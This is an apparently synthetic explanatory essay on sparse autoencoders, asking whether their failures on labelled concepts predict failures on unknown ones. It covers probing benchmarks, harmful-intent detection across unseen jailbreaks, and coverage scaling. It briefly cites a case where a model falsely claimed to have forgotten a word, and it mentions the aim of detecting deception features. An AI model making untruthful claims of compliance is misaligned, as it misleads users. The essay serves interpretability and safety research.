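# Whether sparse autoencoders' failures on known concepts predict failures on unknown ones

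## Sparse dictionaries, known concepts and unknown concepts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that reconstructs the internal activity of a larger one by activating a few units from a very large set. Researchers apply SAEs mostly to language models, in the hope that each unit will correspond to one concept a person can recognise, such as legal citations or a particular bridge. They don't have to name the concepts in advance, as they do with most other methods of reading a network's activity.

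In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, and found units for famous people, deception and errors in code. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported that SAEs did worse than a much simpler tool at detecting harmful requests, and the team cut back its SAE research. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) replied in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that results like these concern concepts people already know, and that SAEs are best at finding concepts they don't. The strength of that reply depends on how well failures on known concepts predict failures on unknown ones.

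### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers called an activation for every token. The list has 512 entries in one small model that SAE researchers often study, and more in larger models. An activation is a point in a space with one dimension per entry. SAEs usually take activations from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

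Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out the picture on which SAEs rest. A feature is a property that the model itself represents, and each feature has its own direction in the space. When several features are present, the activation is their weighted sum:

$$x = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots$$

Here $W_1$ is the direction of the first feature and $x_1$ is how strongly it is present.

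Investigators can rarely list a language model's features by listing its neurons, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues explain this by superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. Storing features along these directions causes some interference, because one active feature looks like slight activity in others. The interference does little harm when features are rare, since two rare features seldom occur together. In a toy experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave a network five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the features were rare enough, it stored more than two, along overlapping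 directions.

The idea that each feature is a single direction is still a hypothesis about large models. Templeton and colleagues rely on it but think it quite plausible that some features are curved or many-dimensional shapes.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE tries to undo superposition. Its first half, the encoder, computes a set of non-negative numbers from the activation $x$:

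$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad i = 1, \dots, F$$

ReLU replaces any negative value with zero. Each of the $F$ units is a latent, and the latent "fires" on a token when $f_i(x)$ is above zero. The second half, the decoder, gives each latent a direction $d_i$ and adds up the directions of the latents that fired:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The full set of directions is the dictionary. Training adjusts all the vectors and offsets to make the following loss small, on average over a large body of text:

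$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\, \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} f_i(x)\, \|d_i\| \,\Big]$$

The first term is the squared size of the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. The second penalises latent activity so that the SAE uses few latents at a time, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. TopK, another common design, drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest latents on each input.

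An SAE's width, $F$, is its number of latents, and its L0 is the average number that fire at once. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet's middle layer. In each, fewer than 300 latents fired per token on average, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Width can overstate the number of latents in use, since about 65% of those in the largest SAE never fired over a sample of ten million tokens, leaving roughly 12 million that did.

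No term in the loss measures whether a latent matches a real feature of the model, or any concept at all. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, likewise notes that the loss rewards reconstruction and sparsity, so whether an autoencoder recovers a given structure has to be tested separately.

### Descriptions and probes

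Training produces latents that have numbers but no names. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) names its latents with an automatic procedure. A language model reads passages on which a latent fires and writes a short description of what they share. It then uses the description to predict how strongly the latent fires on other passages. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. The descriptions are guesses, and some score poorly. Among the first five latents of one dictionary, a description about the letter "W" scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which means it did not help predict the latent's activity.

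The standard tool for known concepts is the linear probe. An investigator labels examples by whether they contain the concept, then fits a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $w \cdot x + b$ is positive for activations $x from examples with the concept and negative for the rest. A sparse probe is fitted the same way, but to a few latents instead of the whole activation. With only one latent, it tests whether any single latent in the dictionary is enough to detect the concept. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* ranked latents by how much their mean activity differed between the two groups, kept the top 16 or 128, and compared the resulting probes with ordinary ones on 113 labelled datasets.

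### Two senses of "unknown"

In a footnote, Peng and colleagues define a concept as unknown when the researcher cannot specify beforehand that it is the one that answers the question. The concept may be familiar once someone points it out. In their example, a researcher studying which news headlines attract clicks knows what surprise is, but may have no idea that it predicts clicks. On this definition, whether a concept is unknown depends on the question, so a concept used as an input to one study can be a discovery in another.

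A concept can also be unknown in a stronger sense, when nobody has anticipated it at all. The best-documented case comes from OthelloGPT, a small transformer that earlier researchers had trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. To find the state of the board in its activations, they labelled each square black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, so they concluded that the model encoded the board in a non-linear way. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the encoding was linear by using labels no one had tried, marking each square as "mine", "yours" or empty relative to the player about to move. Linear probe accuracy rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%. The original labels had failed because a piece's colour depends on both whose piece it is and whose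 turn it is, and a linear probe cannot combine those two facts in the way required.

Templeton and colleagues cite this episode in favour of SAEs, arguing that an SAE would not have assumed black and white. That is true, but an SAE can avoid a wrong assumption without finding the right concept. People using probes found "mine" and "yours". Templeton and colleagues also cite a 2024 report in which Robert Aizi found only 9 of 180 board-state features in an SAE trained on OthelloGPT.

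Surprise was unknown to the researcher studying clicks, but it is easy to label, so a tester can check at any time whether a dictionary has a usable latent for it. Nobody can run that check on a concept that is unknown in the stronger sense until someone has found it by another route. Conclusions about such concepts have to rest on extrapolation or on cases that were discovered later.

### The argument from known failures

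Tests on known concepts have turned up four kinds of failure:

- The dictionary has no latent for the concept.
- A latent exists but does not fire on some of the concept's true cases.
- The concept is in pieces, spread over several narrower latents.
- Part of the activation goes unexplained, and the concept may lie in that part.

One latent can show more than one of these. Cunningham and colleagues describe a latent that fires almost only on apostrophes but skips many of them. Other latents cover the apostrophes in words like "we'll" and "don't". A reader of the first latent's description would mistake it for a general apostrophe detector.

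The case for expecting the same trouble with unknown concepts runs as follows.

1. An SAE trains on activations alone, and no human label enters its loss.
2. Whether people have labelled a concept therefore makes no difference, in itself, to how well the dictionary captures it.
3. So failures on labelled concepts are a sample of the dictionary's failures on concepts in general.
4. On labelled concepts, dictionaries fail often and in all four ways.
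5. Hence dictionaries also miss, split or unreliably detect concepts that nobody has anticipated.

The first premise holds, as the formula shows. The step from the second to the third is weaker, because a loss that ignores labels can still be sensitive to properties that correlate with labels, most clearly frequency. Templeton and colleagues found a systematic relationship between how common a concept is and how large a dictionary must be to have a latent for it. People also tend to have words and datasets for common things. If unanticipated concepts are rarer on the whole, tests on labelled concepts make a dictionary look better than it is, and the case for the conclusion is stronger than the premises suggest.

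The bias can also run in the opposite direction, because testers choose concepts that matter to people, and the model may not represent them. One of Subhash and Josh's datasets asks whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page. A commenter on their post argued that even an ideal SAE, with a clean latent for every feature in the model, might do worse than an ordinary probe on such a task, because the probe can add up many features that are each weakly related to the answer. Smith and colleagues similarly leave open the possibility that the model doesn't treat harmful intent as a basic concept, in which case the SAE is working as intended. An SAE's failure on a concept the model doesn't represent is poor evidence about concepts the model does represent.

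Even a perfectly fair sample could show only what share of unanticipated concepts is probably missing from a dictionary, not which ones.

### The reply from discovery

Peng and colleagues accept most of the negative results but dispute their relevance. They observe that the concept is an input to the task when a tester detects a known concept or steers a model towards it, whereas in discovery the concept is the output. For example, an investigator who wants to know what makes headlines popular can train an SAE on headlines, pick out the latents whose activity predicts clicks, and treat their descriptions as hypotheses. The dictionary can be incomplete for this purpose, as long as some of its latents are clear enough to notice and relevant enough to pursue.

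The reply also addresses unreliable latents. Once a latent has suggested "surprise", the investigator can label the headlines for surprise, by hand or with a language model, and test the hypothesis on those labels. These labels would correct for a latent that had fired on only half of the surprising headlines. Another comment under Subhash and Josh's post concedes much of this, saying that the probing results are not very important for someone who only ever wanted unsupervised discovery. Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise see a stronger case for SAEs in exploration than in predicting a target chosen in advance.

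Relabelling protects well against false leads, but it doesn't help with a concept that never makes the list of leads, whether because the dictionary has no latent for it or because its latent fires too erratically to correlate with clicks. The reply therefore doesn't refute the argument's conclusion. Both can be right, because the argument is about what a dictionary omits, while the reply is about whether those omissions matter for a particular task.

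### Three jobs for a dictionary

The most forgiving job is to find at least one useful lead. Templeton and colleagues give an example from a test of honesty. They asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, which it has no means of doing, and it claimed to have complied. Looking at which latents fired just before the answer, they noticed one for internal conflicts and dilemmas, which they say they might not have predicted. When they forced that latent to twice its usual maximum, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. Had the dictionary lacked that latent, they might have found another, or nothing, and would have lost some time. (Forcing a second latent, for openness and honesty, also produced a truthful answer.)

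Explaining one particular output is harder, because the investigator no longer chooses which concepts to look at. Peng and colleagues describe work by Lindsey and others on how a language model completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" and second in "rabbit". At the end of the first line, latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were already active, which suggests that the model had chosen the rhyme before writing the second line. In another case, the model added 36 and 59 by combining a latent for a units digit of 5 with one for sums of roughly 40 plus 50. Explanations like these require a dictionary that contains the concepts the model used on that input, with latents that are specific enough. Peng and colleagues note that if the rabbit latent had fired on all animals, it would have been hard to tell whether the model was planning or improvising. A dictionary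 with many other useful latents can still fail to explain an output because it lacks the one latent the explanation needs.

The third job, declaring that something is absent, was part of the motivation for the field. Elhage and colleagues wanted to be able to say that a model will never deliberately deceive, and to catch safety problems nobody had thought of, by listing every feature in the model. Cunningham and colleagues call this ambition "enumerative safety". Because a model that represents the world will also have features for deception, Elhage and colleagues had in mind subtler claims, for instance that none of these features takes part in certain computations. Such a claim still requires a list that includes every feature for deception. The essay *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions whether listing features is a good strategy at all if a model's computation does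 not consist entirely of features.

Missing features and latents that fail to fire both matter when a dictionary is used to show that a model does not represent a concept. Templeton and colleagues think it quite likely that their dictionaries are orders of magnitude short of all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and they have no estimate of the total. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, a search may fail because of the choice of activations to study, the constraints built into the dictionary, the text it was trained on, or an encoder that did not detect what was there. An investigator has to rule out each of these before concluding that the model does not represent the concept.

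## What a missed concept on a labelled task shows

On many labelled tasks, SAE latents detect a concept less well than a linear probe does. The implications for unlabelled concepts depend on why the latents fall short, and a poor score can have several causes.

### 113 classification tasks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test, which Subhash and Josh's post is also about. Each of their 113 datasets poses a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a named athlete plays basketball. They used the activation at the text's last token in Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, and SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind trained on the Gemma models. They scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing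 scores 0.5 and a perfect probe 1.

They expected SAEs to help most where ordinary probes struggle, so they made the tasks harder in four ways:

- few training examples, down to two
- unequal classes, with positives making up as little as 5% or as much as 95% of the examples
- wrong labels on up to half of the training examples
- test texts unlike the training texts, for example in another language

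The main comparison imitates a practitioner who tries five ordinary classifiers on the activations, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and scores it on fresh test data. The practitioner then repeats the process with SAE probes added to the options. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe did best on validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. With scarce data or unequal classes, SAE probes were chosen on up to 40 tasks, but the average test score still didn't improve. Validation data are misleading when labels are wrong or test texts differ from the training texts, so there Kantamneni and colleagues compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. The SAE probe did no better with wrong labels and often did worse on unfamiliar texts.

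An earlier report from Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAE probes when they used each latent's maximum over the whole text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, and the share of tasks on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use the whole text.

One of their latents, described as "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations the score dropped to 0.64, because the latent did not fire on the French phrase at all. A tester with only English examples would have counted the concept as found, even though the latent covered it only partly.

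Newer kinds of SAE have performed little better. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs and found a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports results on the same 113 tasks for seven kinds of dictionary trained on a much smaller model, Pythia-160M. The best single latent averaged between 0.67 and 0.73, and the best five together between 0.74 and 0.80. So a single latent from any of these methods is a weak detector of the typical labelled concept.

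The gap also appears in image models. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) compares a linear classifier with combinations of SAE latents on Imagenette, a small set of labelled photographs. Both are scored by F1, which is high only when a detector finds most true cases and raises few false alarms. The classifier scored 0.998, and the best combinations scored 0.897 and 0.752 for two kinds of SAE. The classifier made more use of the labels, which accounts for some unknown part of the difference.

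### Concepts taken from the dictionary's own descriptions

When a latent fails on one of the 113 tasks, the tester can't tell whether the dictionary has a latent for that concept. For *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) instead sampled 500 concepts from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each concept came with a latent that supposedly detects it. A language model then wrote texts that contain each concept, and hard negatives that use a related word in a different sense.

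The latent with the matching description scored an average AUROC of 0.695, against 0.940 for a linear probe trained on 144 labelled examples. When Wu and colleagues used the same examples to pick the best latent in the dictionary, whatever its description, it scored 0.917, closing about nine-tenths of the gap. So in most cases the dictionary had a usable latent, but matching by description selected the wrong one. Wu and colleagues attribute this partly to the descriptions, which tend to cover individual words and omit more abstract themes. However, the task was fairly easy. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so a latent can do well on it by tracking vocabulary.

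The dictionary held more than its descriptions indicated, which is encouraging for discovery, but someone looking for an unknown concept has no labelled examples for finding the right latent. If the description is wrong, the investigator will test the wrong hypothesis and may drop a latent worth pursuing.

*AxBench* also tested steering, in which the experimenter adds a latent's direction to the activations so that the model writes about the concept. On a scale from 0 to 2, SAEs scored 0.165, against 0.615 for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, and 0.894 for asking the model in a prompt. SAEs did much better in *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), which replaced the automatic descriptions with tags that users of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, had put on their own posts. It matched latents to tags by measuring the share of a post's tokens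 on which each latent fired and finding the tags that this share predicted well. With this matching, SAE steering came close to LoRA's score but still trailed prompting.

Part of the improvement may come from simpler labels, since prompting also scored higher with them. But simpler labels alone would not explain why the gap between prompting and SAEs in how well the text incorporated the concept mostly disappeared. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches and ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts, so their result shows that a dictionary contains some very good latents, but not how many concepts lack one.

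### Harmful requests and unseen jailbreaks

Smith and colleagues chose harmful intent in users' requests, a concept that matters for safety. They wanted to know whether a probe would still work on jailbreaks it had not seen in training. A jailbreak is text added to a request to get a model to comply when it would otherwise refuse.

The training set combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca, both public collections. Smith and colleagues disguised some harmful requests using four jailbreaks, such as a role-play prompt. They also made some harmful-looking requests harmless, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. The final test used requests from other collections, two new jailbreaks and two new harmless transformations. The test set had 3,850 examples and the training set had 4,046.

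A linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B scored 1.0 in training and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar test set. Single latents did much worse, even on the training set. Probes with about 20 latents fitted the training set and handled new examples of the familiar kinds, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Smith and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should have less room to learn accidental patterns.

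They suspected that the SAEs had seen too little chat, because the original training text contained no conversations written by the model. Further training on such conversations closed about half the gap to the linear probe, and training new SAEs from scratch on chat did about as well. Adding the probe's training prompts to the SAE's training text made no measurable further difference, and resetting some of the latents so they could learn something new didn't either.

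In another test they trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation, with no limit on the number of latents involved. Using the reconstruction lowered AUROC by about 0.002 on familiar kinds of request. On unfamiliar ones it lowered AUROC by 0.048 with the original SAE and 0.039 after the chat training. The reconstruction had therefore lost some of the information a probe needs to recognise harmful intent in new settings, but kept most of it.

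Smith and colleagues say they would not have changed direction over this result alone. They also cite the negative results of Kantamneni and colleagues and of Wu and colleagues, and they worry that SAEs have few clear successes over simpler methods, mostly in niche settings. They put basic SAE research aside "for the moment" in favour of other work, such as comparing versions of a model and studying models that experimenters have made deceptive. They kept SAEs as a tool for exploration, partly because an SAE exposed a flaw in their data during this project. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. They corrected the data before running the comparison, and the correction helped the linear probe as well.

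So the SAEs that failed to isolate harmful intent revealed a fact about the data that nobody had thought to check. Kantamneni and colleagues found something similar in a dataset of human and AI writing, where a punctuation latent showed that the AI texts ended in a full stop more often. They could have found this without an SAE, though, because their ordinary classifier also responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it over a large body of text.

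### A count of land-cover classes

Labelled maps of the Earth allow a more direct count of coverage. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) studied AlphaEarth, a Google model that turns a year of satellite images into 64 numbers for each ten-metre square of land. They took 159 classes from published maps, including crops, soil types and kinds of road. They counted a class as covered if at least one unit of a representation could by itself separate that class from other land with an AUROC of at least 0.60. A unit also counted if it was inactive on the class and active elsewhere.

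| Representation | Classes covered at 0.60 | At 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| The 64 original numbers | 151 | 147 |
| Principal components (PCA) | 153 | 143 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 146 | 126 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 140 | 116 |
| ReLU SAE | 111 | 87 |
| Random dictionary, trained encoder | 129 | 110 |
| Random dictionary, no training | 120 | 88 |

PCA re-expresses the 64 numbers along the directions in which the data vary most. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK, and a Matryoshka SAE must also reconstruct the input from a small first group of latents. Each SAE had 1,024 latents, and so sixteen times as many chances to match a class as the original 64 numbers, but none covered more classes than those numbers did. An untrained random dictionary covered 120 classes, so most of the 140 that the BatchTopK SAE covered are not evidence that training found the right directions. Each row comes from a single training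 run, so the smaller differences could be chance.

The measure also puts sparse latents at a disadvantage. Suppose that a latent fires on a share $p$ of a class and almost never elsewhere. It ranks those cases correctly and ties on the rest, so

$$\mathrm{AUROC} \approx p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1+p).$$

A latent must fire on 20% of the class to reach 0.60, and on 30% to reach 0.65. The latents in these SAEs fire on 1.6% of pixels on average. A class spread over ten regional latents could count as missing even if those latents together covered all of it. Benson and colleagues found latents for tropical, dry-savanna and northern woody vegetation, each active mainly in one part of the world.

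A typical original number, by contrast, separates 12 of the 20 broad groups into which Benson and colleagues sorted the classes. It helps detect many things but identifies none of them, so someone exploring the data would learn little from it. Eighty percent of the Matryoshka SAE's live latents match no group. Some of these may represent real properties of the land that no map records, and others may represent nothing a person would name. Counting matches with existing maps can't distinguish the two kinds, although any discoveries would have to come from the unmatched latents.

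### Why a concept goes missing

Smith and colleagues offer several explanations for their result and guess that more than one contributes. Including those from other researchers, there are six main candidates.

| Explanation | What it implies for unknown concepts | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The SAE failed to learn a concept that the model uses | It probably misses unknown ones too | Pushing activations along the concept's direction changes the model's behaviour as expected, but no latent has that direction |
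| The model has no single unit for the concept, and the probe adds up many | The model's own features may all be there, but blends of them have no latent | Scores rise gradually as the probe gets more latents, whatever the SAE's width |
| The model has a slightly different concept | The latent may be a better lead than the human label | The latent predicts the model's own behaviour better than the label does |
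| The SAE's training text lacked the concept | It misses unknown concepts absent from that text | More training on suitable text produces the latent |
| A sparse probe is a poor classifier even on a perfect dictionary | Nothing | The gap remains in a model whose features are already known |
| The latent exists but has a wrong description | Investigators overlook or misread it | Labelled examples pick out a latent that its description did not suggest |

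*AxBench* is good evidence that wrong descriptions can cause misses, and the chat experiment is good evidence that missing training text can too. Adding the missing text is harder for unknown concepts, because an investigator who doesn't know what is missing doesn't know which text to add. Smith and colleagues could choose chat data because they knew their target concept occurs in chats. Even in their case, missing text explains only part of the problem, since adding the probe's own prompts brought no further gain.

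A concept made of many parts can seem to be missing from a dictionary that contains every part. Suppose the concept is the sum of $m$ independent features of equal variance, and the dictionary has a perfect latent for each. A probe that uses $k$ of those latents can reach a correlation of at most $\sqrt{k/m}$ with the full sum. With 100 features, a single latent reaches 0.1 and 16 latents reach 0.4. Harmful intent fits this pattern, as single latents failed and about 20 did well on familiar data. However, a single feature that the SAE had split into 20 narrower latents could produce the same curve, so the curve alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

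Intervening on the model would be more decisive, because it tests whether the model uses the direction. The linear probe's weights may be a poor choice for this, because a direction that classifies well may steer badly. In *AxBench*, the linear probe's direction scored 0.098 on steering, while the difference between the average activations with and without a concept scored 0.239, although both detected concepts equally well.

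A reader commenting on Smith and colleagues' post suggested that the model's concept may differ slightly from the benchmark's. The model might represent "schmarmful" intent, which matches the benchmark's definition of harmful intent in about 98% of cases. A latent that tracked schmarmful intent would make some errors on the benchmark but still be the right one for understanding the model. The reader suggested testing latents on what the model does next, such as whether it refuses.

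Kantamneni and colleagues found a related case in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One latent that fires on ungrammatical text had an AUROC of only 0.76. Many of the sentences on which it disagreed with the labels were mislabelled, and a majority vote of three language models rejected 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. On the sentences with rejected labels, the single latent was more accurate than a probe with 128 latents, which was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. The methods were about equally accurate across all the sentences. Logistic regression had learned the labellers' mistakes along with the concept, so part of the latent's apparent failure was due to wrong labels.

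Even a comparison with a linear probe assumes that the probe's success carries over to new situations. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that it often doesn't when a model has more concepts than dimensions. In its test, the training data pair concept 1 with concept 2 and concept 2 with concept 3, while the new data pair 1 with 3. Both linear probes and SAEs fail on the new pair. The paper proposes keeping a learned dictionary but working out the active concepts separately for each input. If that is right, some misses come from the SAE's encoder, and the dictionary may still contain the concept's direction.

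### What Marks and Nanda disagreed about

Soon after Smith and colleagues published their post, its last author, Neel Nanda, debated the result with Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher. Marks copied the exchange into the post's comments.

Nanda distinguished three early hopes for SAEs: that they would find things nobody had anticipated, represent concepts crisply, and break activations down completely. Nanda wrote that the first "remains promising" and that the study had tested the other two. Marks disagreed that it had tested them, arguing that even an SAE that broke activations down perfectly might not give sparse probes that generalise much better than ordinary ones. In Marks's view, the study tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts. That idea could be false for every interpretability method, so its failure is not evidence against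 SAEs in particular. Kantamneni and colleagues, who include Nanda, similarly concede that even the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage in their own tests.

Nanda replied that a slightly worse score would have been acceptable, but that a large gap implied the SAEs had not found the right concepts, "whether because harmful intent isn't a true concept, or because our SAEs suck". Nanda added that the change of priorities was also based on other failed applications and on known defects such as missing features and low sensitivity. Marks accepted that such defects count against SAEs in particular, but thought that when a plain classifier beats an SAE, it usually shows that the task needed interpretability less than people had supposed. Arthur Conmy, another DeepMind author, agreed with most of this and had lost some confidence in interpretability more broadly, but still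 thought SAEs had produced too little for the effort put into them.

Marks is right about the sparse probes, because a low score could mean either that the dictionary lacks what is needed or that a few latents are not enough to express it. The probe on the reconstruction avoids this problem because it can use everything the SAE preserved. A complete and accurate SAE would have left its score unchanged, so the loss of 0.048 on unfamiliar requests is direct evidence that the SAE was incomplete in a way that mattered. This failure is much smaller than the scores of single latents suggest.

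## Estimating coverage from how common concepts are

A test on labelled concepts produces a miss rate, the share of those concepts for which the dictionary has no usable latent. This rate applies to unlabelled concepts only if they resemble the labelled ones in whatever causes misses. Other differences don't matter, so if dictionaries handle cookery and law equally well, the miss rate on cookery concepts is a fair guide to the rate on legal ones.

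Rarity is the best-documented reason SAEs miss concepts. An SAE has a limited number of latents, and using one for a common concept lowers its loss more than using one for a rare concept. A tester who knows how coverage drops as concepts get rarer can therefore correct for a difference in frequency between the known and unknown concepts.

### Reweighting by frequency

Coverage is the share of a set of concepts for which the dictionary has a usable latent. Let $c(f)$ be the coverage among concepts of frequency $f$, and let $u(f)$ be the share of unknown concepts that have that frequency. The coverage of the unknown set is then

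$$C_{\text{unknown}} = \sum_f u(f)\, c(f).$$

Pollsters make the same correction when they have interviewed too many city residents. The tester gets $c(f)$ by grouping labelled concepts by frequency and testing each group.

As an invented example, suppose that a dictionary covers 90% of common concepts and 10% of rare ones.

| Set | Common | Rare | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled concepts | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% |
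| Unknown concepts | 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26% |

A tester who assumed that the 74% held for unknown concepts would overstate their coverage almost threefold, even with a perfectly accurate test.

The correction works only if the labelled set includes some rare concepts, since otherwise $c(f)$ is a guess at low frequencies. It also assumes that labelled and unlabelled concepts of the same frequency are equally likely to have a latent. If the unknown concepts in the example were half as likely to have a latent as labelled ones of the same frequency, their coverage would be 13%. A tester can add other causes of misses to the formula, such as how abstract a concept is, but then needs enough labelled examples for every combination of frequency and abstractness.

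$u(f)$ is the hardest quantity to estimate, because nobody can count concepts that nobody has thought of. Unknown concepts may be rarer on the whole, but researchers didn't anticipate OthelloGPT's "mine" and "yours" concepts, even though every position contains squares of both kinds. The SAE trained on that model also missed most of the board-state features, and rarity probably doesn't explain those misses, because the features occur so often.

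### The completeness study on Claude 3 Sonnet

The most detailed measurement of $c(f)$ for a large language model comes from Templeton and colleagues, who checked how completely their three dictionaries covered certain families of concepts. To decide whether a concept had a latent, they followed three steps:

1. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short prompt naming the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which latents fired on the last token.
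2. They took the five most active latents and had the model write a description of what each one fires on.
3. A person judged whether any of the five descriptions specifically gave the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing about the latent.

A description that mentioned Feynman only as one example of a mid-20th-century physicist did not count, but "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" just barely did.

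Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. But Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the dictionary with 34 million latents.

To find out what determines whether a concept has a latent, they took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts that a single word expresses with little ambiguity, and whose frequencies varied widely. They then counted how often each word appeared between two spaces in text similar to the SAEs' training data, so the total for the metal lead also included uses of "lead" as a verb.

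Elements that appear often in the text almost always had a latent, while those that appear rarely or not at all did not. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts. The frequency a concept needed to have a latent was similar in all four categories, which is some evidence that subject matter makes little difference among concrete nouns.

For each dictionary, Templeton and colleagues found the frequency at which a concept becomes more likely than not to have a latent. This frequency was always slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents, meaning those that fired at least once in a sample of ten million tokens.

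| Latents in the dictionary | Share dead | Alive | One divided by alive latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | once per 1.0 million tokens |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | once per 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | once per 12 million tokens |

When they multiplied each frequency by the number of alive latents, the curves for the three dictionaries roughly coincided. The common curve is S-shaped when frequency is on a logarithmic scale:

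$$c(f) \approx S\big(\log (f \cdot N_{\text{alive}})\big)$$

As $f \cdot N_{\text{alive}}$ increases, $S$ rises from near 0 to near 1, passing one half slightly before $f \cdot N_{\text{alive}}$ reaches 1. Because the rise is gradual, some concepts above the halfway point have no latent and some below it have one.

The rule lets a tester estimate coverage at frequencies where no one has labelled any concepts. Templeton and colleagues calculate that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion alive latents. The full dictionary would have to be larger still, because some latents are dead. The largest dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many alive, so the halfway point fell by a factor of about 11.

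The definition of "alive" may distort the figure for the largest dictionary. A concept that appears once per 12 million tokens has a fair chance of being absent from a sample of 10 million. A latent that responds only to that concept could then count as dead, and the true number of alive latents would be higher than 12 million.

### Why frequency matters so much

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, explain the pattern with a simple model. Suppose that every feature is either present or absent and that features do not interfere with one another. Each time a feature without a latent occurs, the SAE fails to rebuild it and incurs a loss of 1. With a latent, the SAE incurs only the sparsity penalty, $\lambda$. Giving a latent to a feature with frequency $p$ therefore saves

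$$p\,(1-\lambda)$$

on average. The saving is largest for the most common features, so the best use of $N$ latents is to give one each to the $N$ most common features.

This fits the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet if concepts follow Zipf's law, an empirical pattern in which the $n$th most common item is about $1/n$ as common as the first. The last feature to get a latent then has a frequency proportional to $1/N$. Templeton and colleagues mention the same connection but call it speculative.

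The model assumes a perfectly trained SAE, so it predicts a sharp cut-off, but the real curve slopes. Randomness in training may contribute to the slope. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting point. With 512 latents, 92% of the directions in one SAE had a close match in the other, but with 32,768 latents only 55% did. A search for a rare concept may therefore succeed with one SAE and fail with another that has the same width and training data.

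### Where the extrapolation is weakest

The completeness study counts a concept as found when one prompt activates a latent whose description matches at least part of the concept. This can overstate coverage, because the latent may represent only part of the concept or may not fire on most other mentions of it. But a good latent with a wrong description counts as a miss, and the *AxBench* results suggest that this happens often. No one has measured the net effect of these errors on the curve.

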